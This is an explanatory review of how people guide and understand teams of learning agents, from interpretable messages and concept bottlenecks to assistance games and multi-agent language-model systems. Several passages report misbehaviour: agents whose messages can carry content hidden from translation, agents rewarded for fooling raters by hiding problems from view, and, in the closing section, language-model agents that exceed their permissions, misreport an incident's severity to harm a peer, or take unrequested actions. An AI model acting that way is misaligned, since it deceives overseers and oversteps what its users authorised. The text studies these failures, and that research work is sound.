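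In one task, agents that could see only their own square hunted for prey on a grid. The researchers left four prey locations out of training. When prey later appeared there, the agents' messages had a cosine similarity of 0.78 to 0.82 with the language model's sentences, and one of the translations was "Converging on prey location at (1,3)". But the messages did not generalize far beyond the examples. On a larger grid, the similarity was 0.78 when every situation had a reference sentence, 0.67 when three-quarters did, and only 0.30 when half did.

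A message can also be very similar to a sentence and still carry content that the translation omits. If a message of length 1 has a cosine of 0.8 with a sentence, it also has a component of length 0.6 at right angles to that sentence, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. The agents could use that component to pass on something else. Each agent also acts on the average of all the messages. If one cook reports that the lettuce is ready and another that the corridor is blocked, their teammate receives a mixture that may match neither sentence.

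The researchers tested the messages by teaming two trained agents with a language model that simulated a human teammate. The table gives the average number of steps to finish, so lower is better.

| How the trained agents communicated | Hunt, with neighbouring squares visible | Hunt, with only own square visible | Search and rescue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages aligned with English | 8.5 ± 5.8 | 15.5 ± 4.8 | 23.2 ± 10.6 |
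| Private code | 10.3 ± 6.5 | 17.5 ± 4.6 | 20.3 ± 9.1 |
| No messages | 10.6 ± 5.7 | 20.0 ± 0.0 | 32.4 ± 13.5 |

Agents that sent aligned messages did better than silent agents in all three tasks. In the two hunts they also did better than agents using a private code, but the difference is small enough to be chance, since each figure comes from 24 episodes. In search and rescue, the agents with the private code finished sooner. Li and colleagues suggest that in harder tasks, training fits messages more to the task and less to outsiders. No people read the messages, so the experiment does not show whether a person would understand them.

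*Interpretable Learned Emergent Communication for Human-Agent Teams* (Karten, Tucker and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier experiment that did include people. It compared two kinds of symbols that agents had learned to send. The simpler symbols were arbitrary labels, each equally unlike all the rest, and the others were based on learned prototypes. Human partners learned to understand the prototype-based symbols faster and better. They were learning the agents' code, which is a different task from reading an English translation.

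Newer methods still use human language. In *Towards Language-Augmented Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Toquebiau, Jun and colleagues (2025) train agents to describe their observations in a human-defined language and to interpret one another's descriptions. They report that these agents perform better than agents with invented codes and are better able to interact with people. *Learning Efficient and Interpretable Multi-Agent Communication* describes a conflict between performance, brevity and readability. Its method compresses messages into a limited set of symbols and uses text from a language model to align them with human concepts.

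Agents that are language models may not need their messages translated for people. Sun and colleagues call coordination in one such system, FAMA, human-interpretable because its agents talk in natural language, but they cite no measurement of how well people understood it. A person who reads a clear message such as "the corridor is blocked" may still not know whether the cook will wait or go round.

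### Correcting what a robot has misjudged

A designer can make the policy itself easier to understand by forcing it to base its actions on named concepts. In the kitchen, one part of a cook's network might estimate whether the corridor is occupied and which plate is nearest. Another part would then choose an action using only those estimates.

Zabounidis, Campbell and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Learning for Interpretable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tested this with robots playing tag. Defenders had to keep attackers from a goal, and either side could remove an opponent by tagging it. An expert chose five concepts: whether an opponent was within tagging range, the attackers' strategy, which attacker to pursue, and each attacker's direction and distance. Training penalized the defenders for estimating these incorrectly.

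In the strict version of the network, everything the defender observed had to pass through the concepts. A looser version used only range, strategy and target, and had a side channel for other information. At execution, a program could replace incorrect concept estimates with the true values. These are the defenders' win rates, in per cent:

| Game | No concepts | Strict | Strict, corrected | Looser | Looser, corrected |
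|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, 2 against 2 | 19 | 83 | 84 | 51 | 55 |
| Simulation, 3 against 3 | 16 | 74 | 80 | 55 | 57 |
| Simulation, 5 against 5 | 31 | 78 | 86 | 32 | 40 |
| Real robots, 2 against 2 | 35 | 25 | 95 | 10 | 0 |

The corrections made little difference in simulation, where most estimates were already good. Real robots moved differently from simulated ones, and the typical error in an attacker's estimated direction rose from about 18 degrees to about 107. Correcting the estimates raised the strict network's wins from 5 of 20 games to 19. It did not help the looser network, which handled direction and distance in the side channel, where the program could not correct them.

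The researchers also checked that the concepts affected behaviour as their names suggest. When they set the strategy concept to "left", the defenders moved left, and when they set the range concept to "within range", the defenders tagged far more often. This is better evidence of a readable policy than a list of reward terms. However, the researchers left out a full analysis of interpretability and did not ask people to predict what the robots would do.

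A person could not easily make the same corrections as the program, which knew the true values and corrected every mistake at every step. In the largest game, each defender's concepts take up 28 numbers, or 140 for the team. A person could more realistically correct one shared concept, such as the attackers' strategy. But on the real robots, correcting only range, strategy and target gave a win rate of 20%, while correcting only direction and distance, which a person would find hardest to do continuously, gave 80%.

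Concepts may be more practical for finding out afterwards what went wrong. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) gives the example of two agents that collide. A person may be able to see which agent misjudged its teammate's location by comparing the two agents' estimates. In the kitchen, this would also help with credit assignment, because the person could direct criticism at the cook that made the mistake.

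### Explaining a team after training

Another approach leaves the agents' policies unchanged and explains them by observing what the agents do. It works whether or not a person guided the training. In Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2022), *Toward Policy Explanations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, a program reduces each situation to yes-or-no features, such as whether a robot has detected a victim. It then estimates how often each situation leads to another, finds the most probable sequence from start to finish, and charts which robots complete which tasks and in what order. For three robots on a search-and-rescue mission, the chart condensed 63 situations and 577 transitions into three steps.

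The most probable sequence may not be typical. For example, a sequence of seven transitions, each with a probability of 80%, occurs in only 21% of runs, although other sequences may complete the tasks in the same order.

The program can also answer questions such as "When does the drone rescue the victim?" It collects the situations in which this happens and looks for the shortest logical condition that separates them from the others. A basic version answered that the drone must detect the victim while a ground robot does not detect the fire or the obstacle. That answer included irrelevant details and left out the ground robot that had to help with the rescue. The improved version filters the features using expert knowledge of which robots each task requires, so the human input goes into the explanation instead of the training.

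*Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2025) later extended the method to agents that act separately, without a shared clock. Suppose one cook chops lettuce, another fetches a plate, and the two then assemble the salad. Each cook's record shows that the cook's own job came before the assembly, but neither record shows which job came first. The program therefore draws a diagram that leaves the order of these two jobs unspecified. When it answers questions, it uses "must" for conditions whose order is known and "may" for the rest.

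Both papers tested whether people could answer questions about simulated robots:

| Year | Participants | Explanations compared | Average correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 116 | Chart or animation of the likely sequence | 1.8 or 0.9 out of 2 |
| 2022 | 116 | Filtered or unfiltered answers | 5.2 or 2.3 out of 6 |
| 2025 | 20 | Summary of the whole team or a separate graph for each agent | 4.25 or 3.1 out of 6 |

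In another test in 2025, 21 people predicted what the robots would do from a map and an explanation. They made more correct predictions with the new explanations for all three types of question: when agents do a task, why they don't, and what they do next.

The difference between filtered and unfiltered explanations is large partly because the unfiltered ones worked so poorly. If all the questions had the same format as the published samples, four had two options and two had five, so guessing would give an average of 2.4 correct answers. People who read the unfiltered explanations did no better. The statistics also overstate the certainty of the 2022 results. Boggess and colleagues describe a paired test on 116 participants, but the degrees of freedom they report, 462 and 1,390, match a test that treats every answer as a separate observation. The differences are so large that a correct test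 would probably still find them.

The participants also answered questions about small teams, with four robots and four tasks in the 2025 prediction test. In a simulated warehouse with four robots and 19 tasks, an explanation of when the robots do a task contained 153 possible conditions and no certain ones, which would help a person very little. In search and rescue with nine robots, 100 runs produced 100 different diagrams, so a person who had studied one could not expect to see it again. Even a "certain" answer about what happens next can mislead, because the program includes any task that directly followed in at least one run. If the cooks washed up after one delivery in a hundred, the answer would still list washing up as certain.

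These studies show that people can better predict what a small team will do when they are given a suitable explanation. None of the participants had to command, correct or work with the robots, so the results do not show that predicting a team better helps people guide it better.

### Explanations also take attention

In *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming*, Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues (2022) tested explanations on people who were building a house with a robot in the video game Minecraft. The robot gathered and crafted materials. The person could do this too, and had to do all the building. The robot followed hand-designed decision trees with four possible outcomes each. Depending on the condition, the person saw no explanation, a short phrase describing the robot's current decision, or the complete trees.

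In a preliminary study, 48 people watched recorded games that paused every two minutes for questions. The explanations improved the higher levels of awareness, which concern how the robot makes decisions and what it will do next. They did not significantly change awareness of the current scene, which people could already see on screen.

The results were less favourable when people had to play. Explanations helped novices, but the more detailed ones could overload them. Experts performed worse with explanations than without. Paleja and colleagues conclude that paying attention to the explanations hurt experts' performance more than the extra information helped it.

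Participants in the 2025 study by Boggess and colleagues took no longer to answer questions with the richer explanations, but they had nothing else to do. Someone supervising a team must read about several agents while watching all of them. In the earlier fan-out example, a robot could work alone for 60 seconds and each interaction took 15, so one person could manage five robots. If reading an explanation adds ten seconds to every interaction, the estimate falls to 60/25 + 1 = 3.4. The estimate would return to five only if the explanations helped the person give guidance that let each robot work alone for 100 seconds.

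Answering only when a person asks a question could reduce this burden, particularly for experts. Boggess and colleagues leave integrating their explanations into interactive systems to future work.

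## Do the agents end up pursuing what the person wanted?

A person who can predict what a team will do may still not get what they wanted. Suppose the kitchen has a walkway along its west wall that leads to the back door. The team's task return counts only salads, but the person also wants the walkway to stay clear. Compliance is how closely the cooks do what the person asked, for example the share of steps on which no cook stands in the walkway. The underlying goal is for people to be able to get through to the door.

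A team of cooks could deliver ten salads, for a return of 200, and stay off the walkway on 95% of steps, yet still block it all day with a crate that one of them left there. A compliance score based on where the cooks stand would not count the crate. Similarly, a guided Hanabi player could get a perfect score for "5 Save" without saving any fives.

### What each input conveys about the walkway

Suppose someone then puts a shelf against the west wall, so the way to the door runs along the east wall. The person's goal is the same, but different squares have to be clear.

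| Input | What it conveys | How it can fail in the new layout |
|---|---|---|
| Command: "Agent 2, move out of the walkway" | One cook should leave one place now | Agent 2 may stop in the new walkway until the person notices and gives another command |
| Demonstration: people play the cooks and go round the walkway | Which squares the cooks used, but not why | The cooks still go round the old squares and may stop in the new walkway |
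| Label: "wrong" when agent 1 stops in the walkway | That action is bad in that situation | No label covers the new squares |
| Comment: "the red chef keeps blocking the walkway" | Who made a mistake and what it was | If a program turned the comment into a penalty for certain squares, it now penalises the wrong ones |
| Instruction: "keep the walkway clear" | A rule that still makes sense | The policies may have learned that "walkway" means the squares by the west wall |

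Adding a reason, such as "so that people can reach the door", would let a language model identify the new squares, but only if the system consults the model again after the change.

### Following the words and missing the purpose

A program that turns a sentence into a reward can lose part of the sentence's meaning. In one test in *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language*, a simulated robot carried apples and eggs from a table to a sink, and had to avoid a stool while on its way to pick up or put down an egg. GPT-4o first wrote ordinary reward functions, which score an action from the current situation alone. It is hard to determine from that situation whether a robot near the stool is on such a trip. The functions therefore applied the stool penalty only when the robot picked up or put down an egg, and the robots did not avoid the stool on the way. Their average score for avoiding it was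 −35.2, worse than the −23.4 of robots that had not been asked to avoid it.

The paper's remedy is to write two reward functions. One scores the choice of the next job, given the situation and the previous job. The other scores each action, given the situation and the current job. The table gives the share of trained policies that followed each request perfectly:

| Request | One reward function | Two reward functions |
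|---|---|---|
| Deliver all supplies of one type before starting another | 12.5% | 76.9% |
| Avoid dangerous areas while carrying supplies | 62.5% | 76.9% |
| Deliver a different item from the previous one | 0% | 87.5% |
| Avoid the stool while fetching or delivering an egg | 0% | 75.0% |
| Chop the vegetables in a given order | 10.0% | 92.9% |

These figures include only policies that also completed the task, so each is based on few cases. The 87.5%, for example, could be seven policies out of eight. Ratings from people who watched videos of the agents showed the same general pattern. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated compliance with the chopping order at 4.5 with two reward functions and 1.7 with one.

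The researchers tested only single agents, including one in a one-cook version of Overcooked. In a team, "deliver a different item from the previous one" would require each cook to know what its teammates had just delivered. The raters also compared the behaviour only with the written request, not with the reason for it. A person might want the robot to avoid a stool because it could knock something over, but the reward might not cover a chair put in the stool's place.

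### When a clear walkway costs salads

If the quickest route to the hatch runs through the walkway, the request conflicts with the reward. M3HF would then tend to reduce the request's weight, while ICCO's robots would follow the request only as far as their fixed reward weights favored doing so.

A constraint handles the conflict differently. Wang, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Constraints*, start from a constrained Markov game, in which the team maximises its expected return J_r while keeping the expected cost of violations, J_c, below a limit. Their method, SMALL, trains the agents to maximise

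J_r − λJ_c.

The algorithm usually raises λ while violations exceed the limit. Suppose using the walkway earns the cooks 6 extra points per episode but causes 20 violations. At λ = 0.2, the violations subtract only 4 points, so the cooks use the walkway, but at λ = 0.5 they subtract 10 points, so the cooks go round.

SMALL derives the violations from a written rule such as "do not pass through the lava area". One language model shortens the rule, and another embeds the shortened rule and a description of each agent's surroundings. A third checks whether the agent has broken the rule. If so, the cost is the similarity between the two embeddings. Otherwise, the cost is zero.

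In tests with teams of two and four simulated agents, SMALL's agents usually earned slightly less reward but committed far fewer violations than agents that received the same sentence as an input without a penalty. In one test with two agents, judging by similarity alone, without the yes-or-no question, made the agents too cautious. The violation cost fell a little further, from 5.8 to 4.8, but the reward fell from 11.6 to 5.1.

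There is less evidence on teamwork. In the three-dimensional tests, the researchers counted only contacts with hazards, so the results do not show whether the agents obeyed rules about one another, such as avoiding collisions. SMALL sometimes earned more reward than algorithms that were given the true cost of each violation. The researchers suggest that it may have wrongly allowed some risky actions. They describe this as a possible strength because it encourages bold strategies, but it would be a failure for someone who wants the walkway clear. The researchers leave conflicting constraints to future work.

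### Approving of what looks good

Suppose the person rates the cooks through a camera that shows only half of the walkway. The cooks can earn good ratings by pushing their crates into the half the person can't see. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) describes the same incentive in AI assistants trained on people's ratings. If a rater can be fooled into approving of unhelpful behaviour, training encourages the assistant to fool them.

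Ratings can also miss a problem that nobody is trying to hide. In a study of people working beside a robot, *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compared feedback the system asked for with feedback people volunteered. When the system asked, the answers were mostly positive, even though people had formed a negative impression of their safety. Volunteered feedback was less frequent but captured more about how safe people felt. The paper suggests that the wording of the question may not have prompted people to report that the robot came too close, and notes that answering distracted them from their work. Letting people choose when to comment therefore seems to help, but it doesn't remove the agents' incentive to look good.

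### Treating the goal as unknown

Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning changes that incentive. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, model the person and the robot as two players in a Markov game. Both receive the reward R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), where a_H is the person's action, a_R is the robot's and θ stands for the person's goal. Only the person knows θ. The robot has a probability for each possible goal and updates it by Bayes' rule:

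P(θ | action) is proportional to P(action | θ) × P(θ).

These models are also called assistance games. Suppose a cook considers two goals equally likely: the person wants people to be able to reach the door, or wants the cooks to stay near the hatch. The person then steers the cook out of the walkway. They would do this with probability 0.9 under the first goal and 0.3 under the second, so the probability of the first goal rises from 50% to 75%, and to 90% after a second such correction. When the shelf arrives, the cook can work out that people now need the east side. But this works only if the designer included "people can reach the door" among the possible goals.

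The cook gains nothing by hiding crates from the camera, because its reward depends on the true goal, not on the rating. It also has a reason to ask when it is unsure.

The person also has a reason to teach. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a person makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and a robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. The person values a paperclip at θ and a staple at 1 − θ. If θ is 0.49, two staples are worth 1.02 to the person, and one of each is worth 1.00. But a robot that assumes people always do what is immediately best would take two staples as a sign of a strong preference and make 90 more, worth 45.9. If the person makes one of each, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. The person gives up 0.02 to gain 4.1. Someone demonstrating how to treat the walkway might likewise take an exaggerated detour, and a program that simply copies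 demonstrations would copy the exaggeration.

Early tests involved only a few possible goals, but Laidlaw and colleagues scaled the method to a Minecraft house-building game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses. The assistant cannot see the planned house. It earns 1 point for each block it correctly places or breaks and loses 1 for each mistake. Ordinary PPO learned to build almost nothing, because its early guesses were usually wrong. Their algorithm learns to predict the person's actions and the rewards, and uses those predictions to plan ahead. With it, a simulated person needed 158 building actions instead of 200, and the pair completed 80% of the house instead of 71%. Real participants also needed significantly fewer actions, and rated the assistant nearly as helpful as a human expert. When a player broke one block of a wall that was too high, the assistant removed the rest of the extra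 blocks.

The walkway requires this kind of inference, but the game made it easier because the researchers had a collection of houses to use as practice goals and could score every action during training. They also needed a model of how people build, and an assistant with a poor model would misread people's actions.

Combining two kinds of input can narrow down the goal further. Pushing a cook out of the walkway is precise but ambiguous, and "stay away!" doesn't specify what to stay away from. *QuickLAP* (Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues, 2025) combines a physical correction with what the person says at the same time. A language model identifies which features of the situation the words concern and how their importance should change, and estimates how certain it is of this interpretation. The less certain it is, the more the system relies on the physical correction. In tests with simulated people,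 words interpreted in the context of the correction did about as well as the full method, because the simulated people named the relevant feature. But 15 non-experts teaching a simulated car often gave indirect instructions, such as "move to the right lane". For these participants, the full method recovered the intended priorities significantly better than either the correction or the language alone.

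### Several agents inferring one goal

These experiments all involved one person and one assistant, as do more recent models such as *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) and *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026). With several agents, the same behaviour has more explanations. Suppose that in a demonstration, one cook waits at the end of the walkway while another walks through. The demonstrators may want few cooks in the walkway, or they may just have a convention about who goes first. *Multiagent Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Theory of Mind Reasoning* (2023) describes both ambiguities: several rewards can explain the same behaviour, and one combination of rewards can have several equilibria. In its method, each learner infers a reward while reasoning about the other team members' behaviour.

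The agents may also reach different conclusions about what the person wants. If a wall hides the person's corrections from agent 3, that agent still gives the two goals equal probability when agent 1 has reached 90% for one of them. Agent 1 then keeps the walkway clear while agent 3 blocks it. Sharing the evidence would fix this, but requires communication. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues could reduce their game to a much simpler problem for one decision-maker because θ was the only private information. When each cook sees a different part of the kitchen, θ is no longer the only private information.

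### When every agent obeys and the walkway is still blocked

Agents that agree on the goal can still fail as a team. Suppose each cook may push a trolley through the walkway as long as it leaves room for a person to pass. If two cooks follow this rule but push their trolleys side by side, the trolleys together block the walkway and nobody can reach the door.

Rustagi and Saisubramanian (2024), in *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment*, study cases like this, including warehouse robots that together block a narrow corridor. Each robot first plans the best way to do its own task. A central program then calculates a penalty for the joint result and divides it among the robots, and they plan again. To calculate each robot's share, the program asks how much lower the penalty could have been if only that robot had, for example, carried a different load. Leaving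 out a tiny constant, robot *i*'s share is proportional to

bᵢ = ½ × (largest possible penalty + reduction that robot *i* could have achieved).

Suppose two trolleys in the walkway bring the largest possible penalty, 10, and one brings none. Either cook with a trolley could have reduced the penalty by 10, so each has a *b* of 10. A third cook, carrying only a plate, could not have reduced it and has a *b* of 5. The shares are 4, 4 and 2. Because the formula gives every robot a minimum amount, the third cook gets a fifth of the blame for a penalty it could not have prevented.

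The method reduced the penalty more than the alternatives in simulations of underwater robots, a kitchen and a warehouse, even when only half of the robots changed their plans. Two real robots spent 40% of their time in harmful states without it and 10% with it. Another method, in which each robot weighed the penalty against its own task reward, raised the share to 47%.

The robots planned with known models of their tasks instead of learning by trial and error, and a formula supplied the penalties. The method also assumes that one robot's actions do not affect another's task, which is not true of cooks who pass each other plates. The most important limitation is that, in the experiments, robots avoided harm only where they could still complete their tasks optimally, so a cook would not take one extra step to keep the walkway clear. The framework does let a designer set how much task reward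 the robots may give up.

*Coordinated Diffusion* (2026) found a simpler joint failure with two simulated robots that had to pick up a cube. When the researchers guided each robot separately, both sometimes reached for the cube at once, which caused collisions, delays or complete failure. The researchers remedied this by guiding the robots jointly, directing only the closer one to the cube and penalising collisions.

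### When people want different things

Two people may have different goals. Suppose Ana wants the cooks to spend 20% of their time in the walkway, while Ben wants 60% because he cares more about fast deliveries. If each demonstrates what they want, the robots match the average, 40%. But if Ben demonstrates 100%, the average rises to 60%, which is what he wants. Ana can respond by demonstrating 0%, which lowers the average to 50%, but their demonstrations no longer show what either of them wants.

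Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, study this problem for one robot that serves several people. They apply Gibbard's theorem, a result about voting. Roughly, if there are more than two possible outcomes and no single person decides, someone will sometimes gain by misrepresenting what they want. They also show that when the robot uses a common method of learning from demonstrations, a computer can quickly calculate the most effective way for a person to exaggerate, so designers can't rely on cheating being too hard to work out.

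Their remedy is to collect demonstrations that have real consequences for the people who give them. If Ben has to work a shift in the kitchen, crowding the walkway to influence the robots also makes his own shift worse. Each person then maximises

β × (reward from their own demonstration) + (expected reward from what the robot does later).

If rewards are whole numbers from 0 to M, honesty is always best when β is greater than M. This condition is demanding because, with M = 10, Ben must give his own shift more than ten times as much weight as everything the robot does later, and the robot might work there for years. A smaller β can still help. In a vote among three people with three options, a voter has reason to lie for a third of possible preferences when β is 0 and for a ninth when β is 1. The results are mathematical, with a small simulation and no live participants.

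Even if people report their rewards honestly, their reports don't determine how to compromise. Suppose a crowded walkway is worth 0 to Ana and 10 to Ben, while a clear one is worth 6 to Ana and 3 to Ben. The crowded walkway has the higher total reward (10 versus 9), but the clear one gives more to whoever does worst (3 versus 0). Someone has to choose between maximising the total and protecting the worse-off person before the robots can learn what to do.

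Language models do not reliably solve this problem. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (2026) tested leading models as assistants to several users with different goals and levels of authority. Most of the users were simulated. The models failed to keep their priorities stable when users' goals conflicted.

### Do teams of language-model agents stay within their instructions?

An agent that understands an instruction can still go beyond it. Kanchi (2026), in *Permitted but Unauthorized*, notes that teams of language-model agents increasingly share systems where each agent has far broader permissions than its task requires.

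Kanchi tested eight language models in two simulated workplaces, a software release process and a queue of security incidents. Each agent had its own job, but its permissions also let it change what belonged to its peers. Whether agents under competitive pressure did so depended partly on how the system presented the available actions, not only on what it permitted. Enforcing the boundaries between agents did not prevent harm, because an agent could still set a peer back by misreporting the severity of its own incident, which neither of the defences in the study detected. Kanchi therefore argues for checks that consider an action's consequences as well as whose property it changes.

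Cooperation can cause similar harm. If one cook asks another to move a crate and the second puts it in the walkway, they have cooperated but blocked the door for other people. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) studies language-model agents working on software, whose favours to each other can harm an absent team. Penalising harmful favours made the agents safer, partly because they helped less. Telling them which files they had edited before an error appeared worked better. It reduced the rate of harmful favours from 43.9% to 25.5%, and identifying the exact code responsible reduced it to 20.7%. The agents also granted more favours overall. In the kitchen, the same feedback would tell the cooks that someone couldn't reach the door and which crate was in the way.

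Instructions can also weaken as agents pass them on. *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted* (2026) uses the term "constraint drift" for when a rule remains in the original prompt but no longer governs what the agents do. For example, a coordinating agent might summarise "keep the walkway clear so people can leave" as "keep the kitchen tidy", and another agent might then stack crates neatly in the walkway. The paper proposes storing such rules separately, attaching them to every delegated task and checking them before critical actions.

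A test can make agents look more obedient than they would be in ordinary use. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) notes that users rarely list everything an agent must not touch, so a test that states the limits in the prompt measures whether the agent can follow a list rather than infer them. According to the survey *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), removing the stated limits raised Claude Code's rate of unrequested actions from 0% to 17.1%. These results are for single agents. In a team, every agent that receives part of the task has to infer the limits again, often from a teammate's summary.

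Judges can disagree about the limits of an agent's authority. In a validation sample for *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026), a benchmark of agents that exceed their authority, human and automated judges agreed on 97% of authorisation judgements. In one case where they differed, the automated judge treated background information as permission, while the human read the request more narrowly. Similarly, a cook that finds a note about last week's delivery in the walkway has to decide whether the note gives permission for today's crates.
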